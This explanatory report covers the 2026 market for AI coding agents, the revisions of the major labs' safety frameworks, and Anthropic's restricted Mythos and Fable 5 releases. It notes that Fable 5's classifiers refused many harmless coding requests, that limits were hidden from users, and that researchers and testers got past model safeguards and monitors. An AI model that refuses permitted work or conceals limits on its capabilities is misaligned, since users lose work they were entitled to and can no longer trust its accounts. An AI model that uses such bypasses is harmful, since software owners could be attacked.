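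A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees. Twenty are engineers who each spend as much on AI as Snowflake's engineers do, and the other 980 are office workers on Claude's business plan, at under $75 a month each. The engineers would cost the company $1 million a year, and the office workers less than $900,000 in total. An AI developer that wanted this company's business would have to please the engineers first. They are also the employees best able to compare two agents and set up a new one themselves.

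### What companies got for their money

The most detailed study of a single buyer, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 programmers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the main program. The company gave its programmers AI tools without any spending limit. In June 2025 its technology chief told them to double their output within twelve months, which he chose to measure in merged pull requests.

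The company met its target in the tenth month. Merged pull requests per engineer reached 2.31 times their early-2025 level. Pull requests submitted per active programmer, merged or not, rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

AI caused only part of this increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for changes over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a programmer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated gain from AI is 36 percent instead of 50. The main estimate for April 2026 is that output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Output rose by about 12 percent when someone first used AI, and most of the gain came later, as people used it more.

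Even that estimate is uncertain, because people chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. In the simplest model, the average gain over all months after adoption is 42 percent. Two methods designed for cases where people start at different times give estimates of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate AI's effect when it grows over time. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, with results closer to an upper bound than an average.

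The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, but flaws in code can take longer than a few months to cause trouble.

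More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active person from one year earlier, because most programmers active today may be using AI privately. Programmers who used every type of tool, from suggested lines to agents that work alone, recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users install.

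The figure for releases leaves out agents that work entirely alone, because these cannot publish software directly, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in three and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The data don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where agents might be more valuable.

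Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from 180 to 30 percent to the human work that remains, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that they are poor substitutes (at zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work). In a simplified version of the model with one stage and equal weight on both inputs, doubling the amount of code would raise finished output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

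In a much-quoted trial run between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. A random draw decided whether they could use it for each of the 246 tasks. The nonprofit that ran the trial, METR (2026), began a larger one with newer tools in August 2025. It estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 percent for programmers who had taken part before and 4 percent for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers the data unreliable because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. It thinks their absence probably made the speedup look smaller. The first trial is therefore a poor guide to the agents that companies were buying in 2026.

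### Why spending ran ahead of results

A coding agent can pay for itself without large gains. In He and colleagues' study, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per programmer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, the April figure equals less than nine hours of work, so the tool covers its cost if it saves about two hours a week. But this estimate leaves out the time colleagues spend on reviews. Spending also rose much faster than output, increasing more than tenfold per pull request over those nine months.

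Many managers pushed staff to use AI before there was proof that it paid off. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that it expected everyone to use AI effectively, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, as He and colleagues note. A manager who has set a target for AI use will probably count users or pull requests, and both can rise long before profits do. Programmers' own impressions are also unreliable, since those in METR's first trial mistakenly believed that AI had made them faster.

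Companies that waited for proof would have delayed their own learning. In He and colleagues' simpler month-by-month comparison, output reached about 1.5 times its old level after three months of use and doubled only after nine. A manager who expects rivals to go through the same learning period has a reason to start early, even on thin evidence. Paying by use makes that easy, because spending can grow for months without anyone signing a new contract.

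By June 2026 companies were concerned about the cost of AI. Sam Altman called this concern the fairest criticism of AI so far. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the summer, so most customers probably looked for cheaper ways to use AI rather than giving it up.

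### What it takes to change agents

A coding agent works on files that the customer already has, so a company that replaces Claude Code with Codex keeps its code, tests and record of changes. It still has to approve a new supplier, rewrite its instructions for the agent, reconnect other programs and give its programmers time to learn different habits. This is much less work than replacing an accounting system, where years of records have to move too.

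The company that He and colleagues studied switched tools while it was trying to double its output. Its programmers mostly used Cursor in early 2025. Claude Code came into use there around the middle of the year and soon overtook Cursor, which the company had retired by February 2026. Output kept rising throughout. The gains from experience may carry over from one tool to another, though the study can't establish this because it counts use of both together.

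Some buyers plan from the start for the possibility of switching. MongoDB, a database company, uses three AI coding tools at once, including Claude Code. Its chief executive, CJ Desai, says it buys for one year at a time so that it can move to Gemini or Codex if either becomes better. A customer that pays by use can also shift its work to another tool before a one-year contract ends, unless it has committed to a minimum amount.

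In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces. These customers can often buy a competing model through the same account, with security checks and payment terms already in place. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud providers might favour their own models.

Some companies are less prepared than MongoDB. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, polled 500 American executives in 2026. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service tomorrow. The question was about losing a service overnight, which is much harder than switching at one's own pace. It also covered all kinds of AI, not only coding agents, and Zapier's products are easier to sell to executives who worry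 about depending on one supplier.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suddenly switched off its top models for everyone to comply with an order to block foreign nationals. Jan Karstens, technology chief of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for a model to disappear "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. A developer that delays a new model gives customers less reason to leave than this shutdown did, because they lose nothing they already have.

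### The price war of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI tried to make leaving Anthropic even easier by offering companies two months of free Codex if they switched from a competing tool, and by adding a program that moved them over with one click. Anthropic responded within hours, raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent until 13 July, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026).

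Competition then moved to prices. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range also included cheaper models for simpler work.

Large customers negotiate their own contracts, committing to spend millions of dollars a year in exchange for a discount. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that once customers have used up what they bought, Anthropic takes a hard line on further discounts, while OpenAI is more flexible. Parekh (2026) explains in his newsletter that an Anthropic customer that reaches its limit has to negotiate a new agreement or pay higher prices. If a company with a 20 percent discount used up its allowance by September and went back to list prices, each further agent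 run would cost 25 percent more, and the company might then consider switching to OpenAI.

OpenAI told investors that its sales to businesses doubled between the second and third quarters, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue grew by a little under half in the same period, from a larger base.

The clearest evidence of switching comes from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. It looked at about 120,000 companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software startup Reevo, said his company was moving towards OpenAI to save money and depend less on one supplier, but that his preference could change again.

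Although Anthropic's share fell, it earned more from these companies in September than in January if their combined spending grew by more than half. Total spending on AI was growing much faster than that. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies that pay for a service designed to make switching easy, so Anthropic probably lost less than three points a month among banks or manufacturers.

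Customers also came back. In mid-September, the 70,000 business customers of Ramp, a finance company, spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time since December. Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week.

These figures give a rough idea of how many customers a developer would lose by waiting. A developer whose product seemed not to improve for two months might lose six percentage points of the customers who switch most easily, and fewer of the rest. It could win many of them back with a better model. A year's wait would be far more serious, because most annual contracts would come up for renewal in that time.

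### Cheap models for routine work

Other customers moved work to models that neither company sells. In August 2026 open-weight models handled more than half of the text that passed through Vercel, a platform for building web applications, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, Yeni Şafak reports. These customers seem to have sent large amounts of simple work to cheap models and kept paying for Claude where they thought it was worth the price.

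An agent can easily divide its work this way. It might use a cheap model to search files, summarise error messages and write standard tests, and an expensive one to work out why a payment system occasionally charges customers twice. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much and handles 70 percent of the text, the total bill is 63 percent lower than if the expensive model handled everything.

This limits what a developer loses by holding back its best model. Customers who only need routine work will hardly miss it, and cheap models were already taking their business. The developer would mostly lose business on the hardest tasks, for which people pay the most. Investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Hindustan Times that jobs lasting hours or days, such as building a whole app, would become more important to the leading developers as companies gave simpler work to cheaper models.

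Open-weight models can also limit what a long delay achieves. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, Yeni Şafak reports. If a developer kept a model private for half a year, customers might be able to download something about as capable before the private model went on sale. But the lag is an average across many abilities, and an open-weight model might take longer to match the particular skill that worried the developer.

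### Who wanted agents so soon

Programmers didn't need to be persuaded to want coding agents. Anthropic's own engineers started using Claude Code without being told to, and the company's prospectus describes the same happening at other companies, where people who use Claude on their own "become advocates within their organizations". Anthropic was selling shares, so it had good reason to describe its customers this way, but other evidence supports the claim. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI, and outages were frequent in spring 2026, when Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted Claude Code.

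By the summer, sellers were pushing harder. A developer that gives away two months of its product is trying to create demand or take customers from competitors. Most employees outside software engineering still spend little on AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI have set up consulting businesses to help companies find uses for agents in those other kinds of work. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, thinks the right products and sales efforts could matter even more than the best models.

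Managers bought the tools and then pressed their staff to use them. At the company in He and colleagues' paper, an order to double output had little immediate effect on the number of pull requests, but it led many employees to adopt AI, and output rose as each person started using it. Some of the demand was therefore created by customers' managers as well as by AI developers.

Customers may not have insisted on each new model as soon as it was ready. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, but many customers may have taken the newest model because it was available, and would have kept using the previous one if Anthropic had released nothing. The third quarter of 2026 is a partial test of this. TheZvi blames unpopular models for the slowdown, some users objected to the safeguards on Fable 5, and OpenAI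 was cutting prices, but Anthropic still sold over $5 billion more than in the previous quarter.

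## Written promises to pause, and how competition changed them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents earned much money. By April 2026 all three had revised their rules so that rivals' conduct could affect whether they held a model back.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one called for. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outran its safety procedures.

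Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that had begun to give useful help with biological weapons if the filter to block such requests wasn't ready. It would have finished the filter before resuming, even if that took three more months and OpenAI was about to release a competing model.

Anthropic revised the details several times without removing the pause. In October 2024 it began testing models every six months instead of every three, and admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In May 2025, the month it released Claude 4, it narrowed a security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

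By early 2026 the policy was closer to placing a real burden on Anthropic. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. It did not link the two events, though it had more reason to reconsider the requirement when it might soon apply.

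### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a stricter set of measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic itself plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and to log all critical AI development work. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, in which it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

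The company still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving highly capable models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
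- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. It must then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

These conditions don't commit Anthropic to wait in a close race with even one careless competitor. Its race with OpenAI was close that month, when the two released rival coding models within minutes of each other. Nor do the conditions commit it to wait if it only suspects that rivals are well protected or far behind, because they require stronger evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

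Even a clear lead would give Anthropic only limited time to finish its safeguards before its duty to wait ended. If it were six months ahead and the safeguards needed nine months of work, the duty would end once the lead had shrunk enough, before the safeguards were finished.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to cite competitors as a reason to go ahead. If its decision rests largely on the similar risk other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its shareholders, must both approve the Risk Report. In April the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

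### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time magazine by saying that pausing alone made no sense while competitors were advancing quickly, and that Anthropic had to stay relevant to influence safety standards, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026). This account is brief and second-hand, but Anthropic's policy contains much the same argument. Firstpost reports that the company also attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

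Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so it withdrew its promise to pause in anticipation of the problem.

The argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and they learn from it. There is some evidence that they do learn from it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that two of its new internal reports paralleled ones in Anthropic's policy. But companies that copy one another's precautions may also copy the exceptions.

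A pause had also become far more expensive because Anthropic's sales had grown since 2023. The company had just raised $30 billion, according to Shopifreaks. The company's safety argument and its commercial interest supported the same decision, so the decision alone can't show which mattered more.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI pledged in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). It had also promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

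Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings. Under it, OpenAI may release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI later assigned this level to GPT-5.3-Codex. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Under Section 4.3, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", sharing information to support that claim.

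Rivals also affect ordinary release decisions, because OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider the "baseline risk" from similar models that other companies have released when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment, so a rival's model with weak safeguards could make OpenAI's own look sufficient without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after finding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. By November it was requiring more evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says slowed its releases. OpenAI evidently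 became stricter in practice while its published rules still allowed it to loosen them.

### Google's version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, treats a rival's product as one of several factors in deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, rather than having a separate clause for careless rivals. If similarly capable models have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also relax the security it recommends against model theft if comparable public models have weaker security.

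Google's allowance has a similar effect to OpenAI's clause, but Google hasn't promised to announce when it has relied on a rival's product or to stay more protective than that rival. The allowance mainly concerns misuse, including hacking, because Google doesn't list competitors' products among the factors it considers when releasing models that could speed up AI research. Google says that some of its precautions will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

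Google has drawn less attention than Anthropic for these provisions. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, version 3.1 was the only version of the framework that Google published without a press release.

### One coding agent under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent that can break into reasonably well-defended company networks without help. A rival released a similar agent last month, with a filter that skilled testers can defeat in ten hours. The developer is building a filter that should take them a hundred hours to defeat, but needs three more months to finish it. The table shows what would follow under each framework.

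| | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent cross a threshold? | There is no cyber threshold | Yes, High | Yes, if it adds enough expected harm |
| Must the developer wait three months? | No | Yes, if it needs the filter to reduce the risk sufficiently | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable without the filter |
| What does the rival's agent change? | It rules out both promises to delay | OpenAI may accept a weaker filter, if it is still better than the rival's | It makes the remaining risk easier to accept |
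| Can training continue? | Yes | Yes, with strong security | Yes |

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which is surprising for a company that sells so many coding agents. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. A strong coding agent might cross the sabotage or research threshold, but Anthropic's promises to delay would not apply in this example, because the rival is neither far behind nor well protected. Anthropic could choose to wait anyway. If the agent were significantly more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, the company would have to publish how that changed its risk assessment.

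OpenAI would have the firmest duty to wait. Before using the agent widely inside the company, it would also need safeguards against misbehaviour by the agent itself, the requirement at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI met all three conditions, it could release the agent early under section 4.3 with a filter that lasts, say, fifteen hours.

If the agent could instead find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, OpenAI would class it as Critical and have to stop developing it. Section 4.3 also covers AI systems classed as Critical, but it only lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards. OpenAI would have no level to adjust until it had specified safeguards for such a system, so it is unclear whether a rival's release would let development resume.

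### Does the least careful developer set the standard?

Critics fear that one company's weak safeguards could lead another to weaken its own. In the example, OpenAI's filter could fall from a hundred hours of resistance to fifteen because its rival's lasted only ten. If the rival's next filter lasted five hours, OpenAI could go lower again. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but it becomes easier to meet as the number of poorly protected agents on sale grows. Five companies could release agents in turn, each correctly judging that it had added little to the existing danger, and the combined increase could still be large.

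Judging a rival's safeguards is also difficult from outside, and a company that wants to launch has an interest in finding them weak.

Anthropic's change drew harsher criticism over trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI developer's safety promises. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

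The practical case for these clauses is strongest when two products are nearly identical, because keeping a second agent from honest programmers protects few people if criminals can already use the rival's. The case is weaker if the new agent finds flaws that the rival's misses, or if the rival is about to fix its filter.

Defenders can also say that a promise nobody could keep was worth little. A company facing ruin would probably rewrite its policy or find an ambiguity in it, and changing the rule openly beforehand is more honest. But even an unreliable promise can be useful inside a company. While unfinished safeguards could stop the next model, the people building them had a strong claim on staff and computing power. Anthropic counts this pressure among the policy's past successes and hopes the Roadmap will provide it, although the only penalty for missing a Roadmap goal is a poor mark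 that the company gives itself in public.

The argument that nobody could keep a promise to pause is also less convincing for a two-month pause than for a year-long one, because a developer would probably lose few customers in two months. Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period whatever its rivals did, and then reconsidered. None of the three frameworks contains such a promise.

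These frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI, so their wording has consequences beyond the companies. For example, a company that lowers its safeguards under a published exception may still be complying with California's SB 53. However, Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for legal compliance, and a regulator might look at those first.

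### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Dario Amodei also signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He developed his own proposals in two essays that autumn.

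The letter is about the automation of AI research, which coding agents were already speeding up. It warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. But it says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark.

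They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. The government could already hold back individual models, but the measures it had used did not slow all the leading developers at once. Export controls had shut off Anthropic's best models for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026).

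According to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which had 1,224 signatures by the next day. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest".

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a quarter, and a developer that waits while the other rushes a release loses $3 billion of that to its rival. Each rushed release, by either developer, also costs each of them $1 billion in expected damage. The table gives the first developer's result in each case.

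| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| First developer releases | $12 billion | $8 billion |

Each developer does better by releasing, whether or not its rival does. But if both release, each ends up with $8 billion, when each would have had $10 billion if both had waited. A binding agreement to wait could get each of them the $10 billion. If a developer that waited while its rival released would lose only $500 million in sales, though, it would do better to wait even without an agreement.

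Endorsing the letter put little burden on the companies, since it committed them to no delay and the tools it called for did not yet exist. Even so, a notable number of senior staff publicly supported a system that could one day slow their own work. They could do so without asking their employers to accept a disadvantage.

The letter left the next step to the federal government. On 4 September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to act first, calling on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). Each developer could rely on such an agreement only if it had some way to check that the others were keeping to it.

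## Claude Mythos: a model kept from general release for four months

Anthropic had already held a model back once, without an agreement among developers to protect it from competitors. It had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but chose not to release it. Claude went on sale in March 2023. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei later said on a podcast that an early release could have pushed other companies to race and to launch models without proper safety checks. Competitors launched first, and Anthropic lost its lead in the market.

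In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), a profile of the company, Amodei compares this choice to the game-theory problem of that name. Anthropic had held off on a release while its rival went ahead with one.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 did not prevent a race, because ChatGPT started one. The cost of the delay is impossible to determine, since Anthropic had no commercial sales to lose at the time and nobody knows whether a Claude chatbot would have become as popular as ChatGPT. The explanation of the motive also comes from Amodei himself, who gave it after ChatGPT's success had made the decision look expensive. By 2026 Anthropic had a large business to protect, so its handling of Mythos is a harder test of its willingness to delay a release.

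### From February to June

Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. A participant in a forum thread started by joanv says the company began using them internally on 24 February, the day it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. People in the thread speculated about whether Anthropic had arranged for the dates to coincide, but reached no conclusion. The new policy had no threshold for hacking ability, so it did not require Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

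In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Its security team had found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when asked, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. TheZvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether. Anthropic had also initially withheld Claude in 2022, but it had not announced that model.

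This kind of hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming. An agent that can find the cause of a wrong discount in an online shop's code can also work out how a dishonest customer might change the price of an order, and then write a program to do it. A developer that makes its coding agent much better at debugging will probably also make it better at hacking.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Willison notes that the partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing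 the flaws had become the bottleneck.

The newsletter Tech Trenches, which is strongly critical of Anthropic, says that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to limit access. Mythos was large and expensive to run, and the company was already struggling to serve its existing customers. A limited release also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Mythos's output. Bloomberg raised both possibilities without claiming that either was the real motive. These possibilities make the decision weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice, because a company that can't supply a product widely gives up less by restricting it.

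On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Claude Mythos. It wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

### A public version with functions removed

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is an updated version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released it to its partners on the same day as Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests to Fable 5 and its answers. If they detect hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions.

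The classifiers block much more than clearly dangerous requests. If a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in her own login page, the system can't easily verify that the page is hers. Anthropic blocks ambiguous requests like this, and a wide range of requests it considers probably harmless, so that the classifiers are still likely to catch a slightly disguised attack. It restricted biology and chemistry even more broadly, sending most requests in those fields to Opus 4.8.

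These safeguards held up well in early tests. Anthropic offered outside hackers rewards for breaking them, and the hackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt but did not complete it. The institute had previously broken through OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours.

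Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to releasing the model in seven days. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. It may also have lowered its standard for precision. On 2 June it described the challenge as building safeguards that were both strong and precise, and on 9 June it said that the ones it had built were strong but stricter than ideal. In effect, it ended the delay sooner by removing more functions. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's spokesperson at the launch, told Fortune (2026) that the company had wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we could".

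Commercial pressure may have contributed. One day after announcing plans to sell shares, Anthropic promised customers a Mythos-class model within weeks, as 9to5Mac notes in *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*. Tech Trenches sees a pattern of safety announcements close to launches and financing, but concedes that it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

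### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by switching off both models for everyone. It said publicly that it disagreed with the order.

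A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the government to act. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards by giving it software to examine. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials.

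Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

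This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which the order harmed. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so outsiders can't weigh the official reasoning against the company's reply. Anthropic supports a legal power for the government to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process with clear technical grounds.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

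Anthropic had spent months deciding when the model was safe enough to sell, and the government reversed that decision in an afternoon. The suspension shows that a party other than the developer can decide whether a model is sold. It isn't evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up sales, because the company had to comply.

### What customers disliked

The complaints began well before the suspension, and by 12 June Anthropic had acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. Anthropic had also hidden some limits from users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

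Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when business customers reached them through another company's cloud, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data. A bank whose code contains details of its payment system might still object to a supplier keeping that code for a month, and Anthropic admitted that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers".

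Most programmers probably saw the classifiers as a small nuisance. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, which would mean fewer than 100 a week in a company whose staff start 2,000. But a security engineer could trigger the filter several times a day, while a colleague who designs web pages might never see it. The 5 percent figure also predates the July classifier, which rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

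There is little evidence that these customers moved to rivals. Mint reports that some Claude users balked at Fable 5's guardrails, and that OpenAI was close behind Anthropic by some measures. The same article says companies were trying to reduce their bills and moving some work to cheap Chinese models, so the guardrails were one of several possible causes of any switch. Anthropic's share of spending among OpenRouter's customers fell during 2026, but OpenAI was also cutting prices and improving its models.

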